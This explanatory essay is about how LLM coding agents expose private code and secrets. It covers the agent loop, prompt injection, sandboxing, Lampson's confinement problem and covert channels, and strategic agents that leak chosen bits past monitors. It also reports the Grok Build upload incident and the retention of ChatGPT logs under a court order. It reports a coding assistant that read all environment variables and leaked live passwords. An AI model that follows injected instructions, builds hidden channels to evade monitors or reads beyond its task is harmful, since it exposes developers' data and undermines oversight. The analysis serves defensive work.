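# Data exfiltration by LLM-based agents: why it is hard to prevent and what containment can and cannot stop

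## What a coding agent sends, receives and runs

Data exfiltration is the movement of data to a party that its owner did not intend to have it. Intruders have long done this over computer networks, but agents built on large language models have opened new routes for it. A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text by predicting it piece by piece. An agent is a program in which an LLM chooses actions, such as reading files or running commands, and sees their results. Coding agents, which write and repair software, are among the most widely used. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can both run on a developer's computer with much of the developer's access. The model normally runs on the servers of a model provider, the company that receives the agent's requests. To work, the agent must therefore send private material from the developer's machine to the provider and receive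 commands in return.

Suppose a developer has a private repository (a project's source code and its history of changes) and one of the project's automated tests has started to fail. The developer opens Claude Code in the project folder and asks it to fix the failing tests. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses the same request as an example and lists six likely steps: run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The agent contacts the provider repeatedly between those steps because the model chooses each action based on the result of the last one.

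### The agent loop

Engineers call this cycle the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Code follows the same pattern. The agent software adds other text to the developer's sentence before sending it. In Codex, the sentence comes after standing instructions for the model, a list of the tools the model may use, a description of the files and network connections it can access, any written instructions from the developer or the project, and the path of the current folder. Some private information therefore leaves the machine before the model makes any tool calls. A folder path can contain the name of a person or project, and a project's written instructions may describe how the company builds its software.

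The provider's server runs the model on this package and returns either a message for the developer or one or more tool calls. A tool call is a structured message that names an action for the agent software to carry out, such as running the project's tests. The model produces only text, and software on the developer's computer acts on that text, so the model has no direct contact with the developer's files.

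In the repair, the agent software runs the tests and adds their output to the conversation, which it sends back to the provider as the next request. That request contains the error report, with its file names and perhaps the data on which the test failed. Later requests contain search results and then the source files that the model requested. Bolin gives the example of a request to read a project's README file, in which the software opens the file locally and includes its text in the next request. The loop ends when the model replies with a message and no further tool calls.

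Each request also repeats everything that came before it. Codex does not rely on the provider to remember the conversation, so each request begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and the total amount sent grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. Bolin accepts this partly for privacy, because requests that stand alone suit customers who have arranged for OpenAI not to store their data. What providers keep in practice varies a good deal. Providers do cache recent text, saving the results of processing it so they can skip that work the next time, but Codex still sends the text over the network. Once a conversation nears the model's limit, the software replaces it with a shorter summary, but the original has already been sent.

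### How much of a repository crosses the network

Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, collected logs of 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for their daily work. The median session included 25 tool calls. At the median step, the request carried about 119,000 tokens (word fragments) of earlier conversation and 875 of new input, and the model answered with 214. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text, so this is about 300 pages sent for every half page received. At the software company JetBrains, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, also found an imbalance. They examined 3.1 million agent calls, and the median call sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) gives an average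 of about 480,000 tokens per request for one company's use of Claude Code.

A provider learns less than these totals suggest, because most of the text is repetition. The sessions that Zhu and colleagues studied sent 54.9 billion tokens. Excluding each session's opening request, only about 430 million of those were new text from users and tools, an average of roughly 100,000 tokens per session, or 250 pages. If a line of code takes about ten tokens, that is 10,000 lines, which could be all of a small project or a small part of a large one. A few very long sessions raise the average, and a quick repair would send far less.

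Which files a coding agent sends depends on which ones the model requests. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted the files that agents opened while fixing bugs from a standard test set. Averages for eight models ranged from 1.7 to 17.3 files per bug, and OpenAI's GPT-5 opened only one file in 54% of the cases it solved. When the researchers rearranged the repositories to scatter the relevant code across more files, the overall average rose from 4.8 to 13.2. A day's work on a real project ranges more widely than these isolated bugs. Even on such bugs, reading accounted for 76% of the tokens in the runs that *SWE-Pruner* (2026) breaks down, while running commands and editing accounted for about 12% each. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the more expensive attempts at a bug involved more repeated viewing of the same files, so a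 high bill does not by itself mean that the agent sent more of the repository.

Typical behaviour is a poor guide to the worst case, though. Claude Code can read anything in the project folder and, with permission, files elsewhere. A password in a settings file or a customer's record in the test data enters the conversation the same way source code does. Anthropic's current top public model, Claude Fable 5.2, accepts a million tokens at once, about 2,500 pages, and a session that is summarised several times can send more.

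The potential harm depends on who sees the data the agent sends, who can influence the commands it receives, and what restrictions apply to the machine that runs them.

### Who sees the data that goes out

Anthropic encrypts the traffic between Claude Code and its servers with TLS, so someone listening in on a café's wireless network gets only scrambled data. But Anthropic's server has to decrypt the request because the model needs the text to answer. Defra's *Claude Code*, a guide from the British government's environment department, says that encryption keeps others from reading the data on its way, but that Anthropic "can still read your prompts and responses to provide the service".

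A coding agent's requests don't always go directly to the model provider. Codex lets users change the address to which it sends requests, and some developers use a router, a service that forwards traffic between the agent and the provider and can read all of it. A company can also run a model on its own machines, as the company in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* did for part of the period studied. Requests to such a model don't have to leave the company.

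People use the word "leak" for two different events. *Can You Trust Your Copilot?* (2025) uses it for the case of Samsung, which banned ChatGPT after employees put confidential code into it. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) uses it for attacks in which hidden instructions make a model send sensitive data to an attacker. In Samsung's case, users disclosed data to a provider they had chosen, and the damage from such disclosure depends on what the provider stores, which of its staff can see it, and whether it trains later models on it. The attacks are theft, because the data reaches an outsider whom nobody chose.

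Disclosure to the provider and theft need different remedies. A contract that forbids the provider to keep data reduces the harm from disclosure but doesn't prevent theft. A network rule that blocks every address except the provider's makes theft much harder, but the agent still sends the provider the same data.

Disclosure and exfiltration sometimes overlap. Samsung's employees chose to send code to ChatGPT, but the code belonged to Samsung, which had not meant OpenAI to have it, so from Samsung's point of view the disclosure was also exfiltration. The same is true when an agent uploads far more than its user had reason to expect. It still helps to ask of any reported "leak" who ended up with the data, and whether anyone with the right to agree to that had done so.

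### Who can influence the commands that come back

The model composes its tool calls from all the text in the request, and the developer wrote very little of that text. *Agentic AI and Security* says the basic weakness is that an LLM has no rigorous way to separate instructions from data. Everything reaches it as one long document. In the repair, the developer's sentence arrives alongside error messages, source files and perhaps library documentation written by a stranger. If that documentation includes a sentence addressed to the agent, the model may act on it.

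Security researchers call this prompt injection, meaning that a model treats text written by an outsider as instructions. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads, as it would here.

Agent makers mark the difference between sources. Codex labels each item in a request with a role, and the roles are ranked, with the provider's and the developer's instructions above the rest. Other software surrounds outside text with a note that it is for information only. These labels help, but unlike a lock on a file, which holds however persuasive the request to open it, they depend on the model's interpretation, and nothing guarantees that the model will give them the intended weight every time.

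Many people can get text into the loop. Gumbley and Ryan, in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, point to the outside programs that give agents extra tools, the "rules files" where projects store instructions for agents, and the code libraries that almost every project depends on. The provider and any router handle the model's reply, so they could alter a command directly, without misleading the model.

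*Agentic AI and Security* uses a rule of thumb from the programmer Simon Willison, who calls the combination of sensitive data, untrusted content and a means of outside communication the "lethal trifecta". A coding agent has sensitive data as soon as it opens a private repository, so defenders mostly try to keep untrusted text away from it or block its outside communication.

Besides stealing data, a bad command can install a worm, which is software that copies itself from one system to others. Worms can spread easily from developers' machines because these often hold the passwords and keys developers use to publish code that other people install.

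### What limits the machine that runs them

Unless restricted, an agent's commands run with the developer's permissions. Anthropic tells users that Claude can do anything they can do from the command line. Gumbley and Ryan note that developers tend to have unusually broad access, often including access to the systems that serve customers. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for the most damage an agent could do with its access, which can be large even when the task is to fix one failing test.

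The main way to shrink it is a sandbox, an enforced boundary on which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. If a command tries to open a file outside the boundary, the operating system blocks it, whatever text led the model to issue the command. A sandbox usually includes egress control, which limits what network traffic may leave. Egress control often uses an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations or actions, with everything else blocked.

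According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs by default with network access turned off, in a sandbox that typically confines it to the current project, and a separate policy determines when it must stop and ask the user. In current versions of Claude Code, a terminal session starts in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones, so the developer does not have to approve each step. A classifier can stop a harmful command only if it recognises the harm, whereas a sandbox blocks forbidden access whatever the command's purpose. Claude Code also saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the developer can undo a bad change. There is no comparable way to undo actions on remote systems, and data that has reached another computer cannot be retrieved.

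The Codex sandbox covers the tool Codex uses to run commands. Bolin notes that tools from outside suppliers are not covered and have to enforce their own limits. Data can also leave the machine when network access is off. In the repair, the test command could not open a connection, but the agent software would still include the command's output in its next request to the provider. Blocking that request too would stop the agent. An agent with a remote model therefore always has at least one way to send data out, even without covert channels, which are paths that carry information although nobody meant them for communication.

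## The confinement problem, from Lampson in 1973 to AI agents

The problem of letting a program work on private data without letting it pass that data on is much older than language models. In the early 1970s, shared computers ran many people's programs side by side, and a user could run a program that someone else had written and still owned. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes the risk in terms of three parties: a customer, a service, and the service's owner. The customer gives confidential data to the service, which is a program, and wants the result and assurance that the owner will not receive the data.

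Operating systems could already stop a service from opening files that the customer had not offered it. Lampson was concerned with the data that the customer did hand over. A service can harm its customer by doing the work badly or by leaking the data. Bad work leaves wrong results, which the customer can use to claim compensation, but a leak usually leaves no sign. Similarly, when a coding agent fixes a failing test, the test passes whether or not the agent also sent a copy of the code elsewhere.

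Lampson required the method to confine any program, including one that its owner had written to leak data. He accepted that some programs would stop working when confined, as long as none of them could get the data out.

### Storage, the bill and covert channels

Lampson listed the ways he could think of for a program to leak information and sorted them into three kinds. Storage channels are files and other records that the service can write and its owner can later read. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, are meant to carry information from the service to its owner. Covert channels are side effects of running the program. A program that works the computer hard slows down everyone else's programs, so the owner could learn something by watching the machine's speed. Such a channel may be very slow, but Lampson pointed out that, according to information theory, it can carry messages reliably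 as long as the effect is not zero.

The bill can leak data because the owner has to see it to get paid. If the service writes the bill, the amount can depend on the customer's data as well as on the work done. Lampson estimated that a strict format would limit the leak to a few bits or tens of bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), but eliminating it would take more drastic measures. Later authors often call this a covert channel too, since nobody meant the bill to carry the customer's data.

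### Four rules and what they cost

A confined program must not keep data between calls, because otherwise it could give a caller's data to the program's owner the next time the owner ran it. Lampson took this requirement for granted and added four rules.

The simplest rule is total isolation, which forbids the confined program from calling any other program. Lampson called this rule "quite impractical". It would stop leaks, but it would also block calls to the operating system, which programs need for basic tasks such as reading a file.

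The transitivity rule is looser, since it lets a confined program call another program if the customer trusts that program or if the same confinement applies to it. The customer then has to trust the operating system, whose developers must find and block every channel through it. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. The MIT computer scientist Jerome Saltzer gave an example of this difficulty in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975). One proposed rule gave every new file the secrecy level of the most secret file its creator had read. Saltzer noticed that this rule closed some channels but could open a new one.

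Masking lets the customer decide what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. For the bill, the service's owner publishes prices, the customer calculates the amount, and the service accepts or refuses it, much as companies do with purchase orders. This works only if the customer can calculate the right answer independently.

Enforcement extends masking to covert channels. The operating system must make the program's side effects match what the customer specified, for instance by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk activity. This wastes computer time, so for customers who could tolerate some leakage, Lampson suggested instead limiting how much information the covert channels can carry.

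### When the owner runs the machine

With a remote model, the developer is Lampson's customer, the model is the service and the model provider is the service's owner. Lampson assumed that the service ran under an operating system the customer could trust. But the provider runs the machine, so it receives the data before the model produces any output, and the owner is the party Lampson wanted to keep the data from. His rules cannot prevent this, because the provider controls the system that would have to enforce them.

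Some critics of agents object to this. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, complains in TechRadar's *Agentic AI has “profound” issues with security and privacy, Signal President says* that the data an agent gathers is "almost certainly being sent to a cloud server". If disclosure to the provider counts as a leak, every agent that uses an ordinary remote model leaks data. But disclosure alone does not show misuse. Customers rarely have evidence about the provider's conduct, so they can conclude little from seeing no sign of misuse.

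A promise of "zero data retention" limits only what the provider stores, as Arize's *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?* points out. Lampson's stronger assurance requires running the model on the customer's own machines or using a service built on hardware that hides requests from the provider. In *apples siri ai or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green describes the purpose of cryptography as replacing "I promise not to look" with "I can't".

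### Confining an agent on the customer's own machine

Lampson's rules are more useful against an outside thief. In that case, the agent software corresponds to Lampson's service, and the thief corresponds to the service's owner. The developer's operating system and sandbox can enforce limits on what leaves the machine, but this brings back the old drawbacks of confinement.

Green compares an assistant that can only read and think in private to a person locked in a windowless room with the files. The data is safe, but the assistant can do little more than summarise messages and draft replies. To arrange a business dinner for six, it would have to know the guests' schedules and allergies, search for a restaurant and send invitations. An efficient assistant might give a search engine thirty facts about the guests, including some that were unnecessary for the search. Total isolation would prevent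 this disclosure, but it would also stop the assistant from arranging the dinner.

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green says that sandboxing an agent with access to information is like running a prison with impregnable walls and an open front gate, through which visitors and packages pass all day. The walls still force all traffic through the gate, but security then depends on inspecting that traffic.

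Transitivity is hard to satisfy for the same reason. The customer cannot confine a search engine and so has to trust it. Codex has the same problem with tools from outside suppliers, which its sandbox does not cover. Green thinks personal assistants may store useful facts for later, which would also break the requirement that a confined program have no memory.

Masking works well for agents whose messages can take a fixed form. In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) had a small open model read invented fault reports and tell a receiving program which of 16 routes each report should take. They also made the model leak one private fact about each report, which it did successfully in all 8,192 test rounds. They then replaced every message with a standard phrase for the route it named, or for a rejection if it named none. The receiving program made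 the same decisions as before, but attempts to read the private fact were right only 49.95% of the time, no better than chance.

The protection comes from the format, so it holds however clever the sender is, and a sender can leak more only by misrouting more reports. By contrast, Pandey and colleagues proved that a monitor that only watches messages cannot, in general, certify that nothing private has leaked. But their fixed format fails wherever the receiver needs free text, and most of what a coding agent produces is free text, including source code.

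### How small a leak has to be

Where neither isolation nor masking is practical, defenders are left with Lampson's less demanding option of limiting a channel's capacity, the rate at which it can carry information. The US Defense Department took this approach in its 1985 criteria for secure computers. In the section titled *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a channel of less than one bit per second was acceptable in most settings. Anything above 100 bits per second was considered high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed.

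A single limit on how fast a channel can leak suits some data much better than other data. A 1993 guide in *The Rainbow Books*, the US government's series on computer security, contrasts satellite images of crops with encryption keys. At 10,000 bits per second, an hour of leaking would release less than 0.2% of a collection of 10,000 images, and the guide treats this threat as negligible. A channel 100,000 times slower could leak a 64-bit key in under 11 minutes, well within the roughly eight hours that the key would stay in use.

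Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, explained that capacity can mislead because it is a long-run average, and a short secret can leak in a short time. They imagined a channel on which each bit takes twice as long to send as the one before. Its capacity is zero because the average rate falls towards zero, yet the first four bits take only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units of time. They proposed that designers also set a "small message criterion", stating the length of message they would tolerate leaking, how accurately and in what time.

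### A sender that chooses what to leak

Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, revisits Lampson's billing example but assumes the billing program is too complicated for the customer to reproduce. The customer can check only that the bill looks plausible, which rules out masking. The only guarantee left is an upper limit on how much can leak, equal to the number of bits each bill can carry multiplied by the number of bills.

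He then supposes that the service and its owner are strategic, meaning that each can reason about what to send and how the other will understand it. Unlike an ordinary leaking program, a strategic sender can pick out the most damaging fact in a record, such as whether a person has a particular diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan, and use the whole channel to send it. The sender and receiver may not need to discuss which question to answer, because shared background knowledge can make the same one stand out to both. Game theorists call such a choice a Schelling point. Only the answer has to cross the channel, and it may be a single bit, so limiting the number of bits does not guarantee that the harm will be small.

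Schroeder de Witt expects this problem wherever trained agents communicate. Nobody can fully specify how a trained model behaves, so nobody can certify that it has no hidden channels. The planning and coordination skills that make agents useful would also help them choose and send a signal. Better models also make better monitors, but he argues that monitoring mainly reduces the number of bits that get through, and that this reduction matters less once the sender can choose which bits to send.

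The older reasoning from a small leak to a small harm still holds if at least one of these conditions is true:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge that would make the same harmful fact stand out to both.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact, which is roughly the number of bits it takes to convey it.

Limiting an agent to one hidden bit per message protects a large codebase almost completely but does very little to protect an encryption key. At that rate, an agent that sends 2,000 messages can leak 250 bytes, about six lines of code. A 10,000-line project, at 40 characters a line, is 400,000 bytes, so leaking it would take 3.2 million messages. A 256-bit key would take only 256. The median session that Zhu and colleagues logged had 25 tool calls. If each call counts as a message, leaking the project would take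 128,000 sessions and leaking the key would take about ten.

Keeping the total just under 256 bits would not protect the key either. A thief with 200 of the bits would have to guess only the other 56, which computers have been able to do since the 1990s. Frequent replacement works better. If the company changes the key every 100 messages, the thief still lacks at least 156 bits when the old key stops working, which is far too many to guess. But nobody can replace a diagnosis, and one bit may be enough to reveal it.

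### How far the argument reaches

The argument requires a sender that selects the harmful fact. An attacker can make that selection for the model by naming the fact in a prompt injection, so an agent that obeys the injection is as dangerous as a scheming agent.

Finding a receiver is harder, because someone has to see the agent's messages and know how to read them. If an agent contacts only its model provider, an outside thief has nothing to read, unless the thief controls a router or can see something the agent later publishes. This is a good reason to restrict the agent's destinations, even if imperfectly.

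Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which language models settled on the same conventions without discussing them. He also cites preliminary evidence, from a then-forthcoming paper, that agents with tools may be able to build hidden channels. He reports no experiment of his own. The early work suggests that coordination depends on repeated contact and shared material, so the scenario is more plausible for agents that often work together than for agents with no prior contact.

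Part of the argument is also older than he suggests. Moskowitz and Kang, whom he does not cite, had already warned that even a tiny channel can carry a very sensitive message. He adds the idea of a sender that works out which message would do the most harm.

The capacity condition is hard to meet, but defenders can sometimes meet it even for a one-bit secret. In the test by Pandey and colleagues, the fixed format limited each message to at most about 0.028 bits of the private fact. A fact that stays the same could still leak over many messages, so defenders using the format still need to limit the number of messages.

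### Checking destinations and checking content

Companies commonly check outgoing traffic with both an allowlist of addresses and a content scanner, which searches messages for recognisable secrets such as passwords. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, considers both necessary but points out that a message can go to a permitted address, contain no recognisable secret, look ordinary to a human reader and still carry private data.

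The gap exists because an allowlist checks only the address, and a scanner checks the text only for patterns its makers anticipated. A message reveals private data if it would have been different had the data been different, and neither check tests that. In the everyday case of Green's dinner, the search engine is a permitted destination, a guest's allergy does not look like a password, and the assistant has not hidden anything.

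Stricter scanning cannot stop every leak, since an agent can always convey one bit by sending a message or staying silent. Metere therefore aims to make leaks too slow to be useful and to measure what remains. His monitor rewrites messages into standard forms, can delay or block them, and keeps a running budget of suspected hidden bits for each destination. In tests against fifteen methods of hiding data in text, images and sound, it reduced the measured leak to zero on every channel except one in images, which it could only limit because removing it would have ruined the pictures.

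Those results cover only the methods Metere thought to test, and a capable attacker would look for one he had missed. Lampson had a similar fear, that designers would overlook a channel. Information-flow control instead labels private data at the source and tracks the labels through the agent's work, so the decision to send a message can depend on which data went into it.

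## Grok Build, ChatGPT logs and what a provider receives and keeps

In July 2026 a researcher who publishes as cereblab found that Grok Build, a coding agent from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, was sending xAI whole repositories, including files the agent had never opened. xAI is now part of SpaceX and also uses the name SpaceXAI. Like Claude Code and Codex, Grok Build runs on the developer's computer and sends requests to a remote model. It also sent data to a storage service, which received most of what left the machine.

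### What cereblab measured

cereblab (2026), in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, describes tests of version 0.2.93 on an ordinary consumer account. The researcher recorded the agent's network traffic on one Mac and planted a unique marker in each test file, so a marker in the recordings showed which file had left.

One test file held two invented passwords. When the agent read it, both passwords went to xAI unaltered, once in the request to the model and again in a session archive bound for storage. The first copy was normal, since any agent with a remote model sends it the files it opens, but the model did not need the second. The invented passwords did not look like real keys, so cereblab accepts that the test cannot rule out a filter for well-known key formats.

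In its largest test, cereblab used a 12 GB repository of random files that the agent never read. The session's five requests to the model totaled about 192 KB. The software also sent 5.10 GiB to storage, mostly in pieces of about 75 MB, and xAI's server accepted every piece. Storage therefore received about 27,800 times as much data as the model did, and this is a minimum because cereblab stopped recording while the upload was still running.

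The 192 KB is the amount of data the model traffic carried. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* describes it as what the coding task required, but the measurement doesn't show that, and cereblab did not keep the prompt for this session. The measurement proves that the model had not read the files, since 5 GiB of random data cannot fit into 192 KB. The uploads also continued after the account reached its usage limit and the server began refusing requests to the model.

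The amount of data uploaded could not prove that any particular unread file had left the machine, so cereblab planted a marked file in a real project and told the agent to reply "OK" without opening anything. Grok Build uploaded the project anyway, packed in a standard format of Git, the program most developers use to record changes to code. cereblab unpacked the captured upload and found the marked file intact, along with the rest of the project's 47 files and its full history. A second, unrelated project gave the same result.

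The history keeps old versions of files, so a developer who once saved a password in a project and later deleted it would still have sent that password to xAI.

Before the test with the marked file, cereblab had switched off a setting called "Improve the model". The upload happened anyway, and the responses from xAI's server to the software still listed uploads as enabled. The setting controlled whether xAI could train on the data, not whether xAI received it.

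Another user who ran the same version commented that its local log listed 339 queued uploads from four folders, one of them the user's entire home directory. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes a similar report that the tool uploaded login keys, a password manager's database and personal files such as family photographs from a home directory. If that is right, the uploads sometimes went beyond the files that Git tracks, the only ones cereblab had tested.

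According to the security news site The Hacker News, cereblab also tested other coding agents and found that Claude Code and Codex sent no copy of the repository. Google's Gemini sent none while idle, but it hit a usage limit before it could finish a realistic task.

### What xAI changed and what it left unexplained

The uploads stopped on 13 July, a day after cereblab published its findings. cereblab repeated the test six times with the same version and saw nothing go to storage. Since the software had not changed, xAI must have turned the uploads off from its servers. The Hacker News cites an analysis of a later version, 0.2.99, that found the upload code still in place, so at that point xAI could have resumed the uploads without users installing an update.

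xAI replied on the social network X. It said that it never kept code from customers with zero data retention, an arrangement under which a provider does not store requests or replies, and it directed everyone else to a privacy command in the software. Musk promised that all user data uploaded until then would be "completely and utterly deleted". cereblab tested the privacy command and found that it governed what xAI kept and did not reduce what the software sent.

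The company published Grok Build's source code on 15 July. According to CyberInsider's *SpaceXAI admits Grok retained developer data in open source announcement*, it also acknowledged that it had kept coding data by default during the early beta unless a customer had zero retention. It said it had ended that default on 12 July and had always respected the choice of users who disabled uploads.

That last claim seems inconsistent with cereblab's test unless "disabled uploads" refers to a different setting. It may well do so, since the user with 339 queued uploads found options in a local configuration file that did block them. The company's statement could then be accurate but of little use to a developer who had switched off "Improve the model" and assumed that this would stop uploads.

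Publishing the code lets outsiders check what the software is built to send. Willison found remnants of the upload code, apparently disabled, among the 844,530 lines. xAI released the code as a single version with no history, so it does not show when or why engineers added the feature. It also does not show what happened to the repositories on xAI's servers.

Musk said that keeping some data helps with debugging. In *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely objects that debugging does not require a project's history or its passwords. He still guesses that the uploads happened because a few engineers wanted to make debugging easier. The uploads would also be consistent with a plan to collect training data, and no public evidence establishes which explanation is right.

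cereblab's recordings establish that xAI received and stored the data. They do not show that xAI trained a model on it or that any employee read it, and cereblab says as much about training. CyberInsider notes that the company has not published how many users the uploads affected, how long it kept the data or whether it would notify anyone. TNW's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* adds that no independent audit has confirmed the deletion. Even a complete deletion would not show that nobody had copied a password beforehand, so the safe course for affected developers was to replace every password and key in the project or its history.

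### The model, the agent and the client software

The model needs some of the developer's code to do its work, but the agent may read more than that, and the client software (the program installed on the developer's machine) may upload more than the agent reads. Cereblab's test of Grok Build shows this difference clearly. The instruction to open nothing applied to the agent, and a control run suggests that the agent obeyed such instructions, because the forbidden file never appeared in its requests to the model, but the client copied the file anyway.

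Nobody can say exactly how much code a model needs, but the bug-fixing tests by Li and colleagues suggest that it often needs very little. A tool can search a large project without keeping a copy on the provider's servers. Gergely points out that Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX also owns, stores numerical summaries of a project's files on its servers, but not the files themselves.

Agents can read much more than they need when something goes wrong. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the variables set on the computer. These are named values that programs use for their settings and often for their passwords, and the assistant leaked live passwords. It had also repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions. Its "confession" is weak evidence, since a language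 model can write a plausible account of something it did not do. But the behaviour is unsurprising, because a helpful human engineer would also look elsewhere for a missing setting, and it required neither malice nor a prompt injection.

A sandbox that hides the files and variables from the agent prevents this kind of reading more reliably than telling the agent to avoid secrets. Keeping live passwords off the machine where the agent works protects them even if the sandbox has a flaw.

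The user's instructions and the model's good judgement have no effect on what client software does by itself, which makes it similar to the service in Lampson's original case. An allowlist of addresses might not have helped with Grok Build, because in cereblab's 12 GB test the uploads went to the same server address as the requests to the model. A limit on volume would have worked better, since few coding sessions need to send gigabytes.

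Even a careful observer could miss the traffic. The researcher cereblab at first concluded that the large uploads were failing, because the measurements covered only one of the programs involved, but withdrew that conclusion after recording the traffic.

Client software can also expose data without sending it to the provider. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) describes a problem found by the security company Apiiro. Claude Code saves commands that a user has approved so it does not have to ask again, and some of those commands contain passwords or keys. Developers published the saved file along with their projects, and Apiiro found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public GitHub repositories. Anthropic's retention terms are irrelevant to this leak because anyone could read the file.

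### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

A provider's own policy does not fully determine how long it keeps the data it receives. In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that the order included conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws gave them a right to erase. Wang considered it too early to weigh the burden against the value of the evidence. Within days she refused OpenAI's request to reconsider.

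OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT. It also covered customers of OpenAI's API, the interface through which other software sends requests to its models, unless they had zero data retention. A company that had built its own coding agent on an ordinary API account was therefore included, even though it had no part in the lawsuit. ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, the versions for large organisations and universities, were exempt.

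OpenAI kept the preserved data apart from its other systems and said only a small legal and security team could see it. It fought the order from the start, calling it an overreach that conflicted with its promises to users.

OpenAI's duty to save new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved on 9 October. That agreement, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), still required OpenAI to keep most of the data it had already saved. The exception was data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep saving new logs from accounts linked to a list of websites the news organisations had named. The agreement set no date for deleting the older logs, which OpenAI describes as coming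 from April to September 2025.

A user who deleted a conversation in June 2025 could therefore have expected it to be gone by July, but OpenAI may still have it. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported in November that the parties to the lawsuit were still waiting for a summary judgment, a ruling that could decide claims without a trial.

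The Times wanted to read conversations as well as have OpenAI preserve them. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the newspaper asked for 1.4 billion of them in May 2025. Wang later ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million. OpenAI asked her to reconsider on 12 November 2025 and appealed to the district judge later that month, but it lost and complied.

OpenAI first processed the conversations to try to remove or mask names and other private details, and it restricted how the Times could copy and print them. These measures lower the risk to users but probably do not eliminate it, since a person's description of their own work or illness can identify them without a name. OpenAI says that Wang and the Times both pointed to another case, in which Anthropic was willing to produce five million user conversations.

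The publishers have since asked the court to punish OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accuse the company of deleting ChatGPT logs and concealing tools that could search its data for their articles. OpenAI had denied an earlier accusation of destroying evidence. The publishers have had lawyers, court orders and more than two years, yet they still disagree with OpenAI about what it kept, and an ordinary customer has far fewer ways to find out.

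### What the retention terms promise

OpenAI and xAI (now called SpaceXSI in its documentation) make similar promises to business customers. The OpenAI terms used here are those it published during its dispute with the Times, and xAI's come from SpaceXSI's *Security*, updated in October 2026.

| Type of customer | OpenAI | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | Removes a conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it | Asks Grok Build users for permission to keep their data and lets them change the choice later |
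| Businesses using the API | Removes requests and replies from its logs after 30 days | Deletes requests and replies after 30 days |
| Customers with zero retention | Does not log requests or replies | Does not write requests or replies to disk |

Administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu accounts choose how long OpenAI keeps their conversations. Neither company trains on business customers' data by default, and consumers can use a setting to control whether their data is used for training. Grok Build's permission screen resulted directly from the July episode. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026) dates the screen's appearance in the documentation to 28 July, about two weeks after the uploads stopped.

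Thirty days is a long time to retain a stolen password that may still work, and all of OpenAI's deletion periods have an exception for data that the law requires it to keep. Zero retention avoids both problems. The preservation order did not affect customers with zero retention because OpenAI had no stored data of theirs to preserve.

SpaceXSI recommends against zero retention for most customers because it disables every feature that depends on stored data, such as uploading a file once for use in several requests or continuing a conversation without resending it. Coding agents can instead resend the whole conversation with each request, as Codex already does.

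Providers can also change what zero retention covers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began keeping data from those models for 30 days to support its safety work, despite zero-retention agreements with several business customers, according to Axios. Providers have good reason to keep requests, since they cannot otherwise investigate misuse that spans several of them. But a customer can now lose zero retention by switching to a newer model.

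The exception also applies to customers who use a provider's models through an intermediary. The code editor Zed offers models from several providers, and its *AI Privacy* states that its zero-retention agreements exclude models that a provider has designated for safety retention, including those Anthropic calls "Covered Models". Developers who use an intermediary therefore depend on both its terms and the provider's, and if the intermediary is a router, they may not know the provider's terms.

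### How far to trust the provider

Most developers can reasonably accept these terms. Many companies already keep their code, email and customer records on other companies' servers under similar contracts, and an AI provider that broke such a contract would risk lawsuits and losing its business customers. SpaceXSI also says it complies with SOC 2 Type 2, a standard that adds some assurance because an outside auditor examines whether a company's security controls worked over several months.

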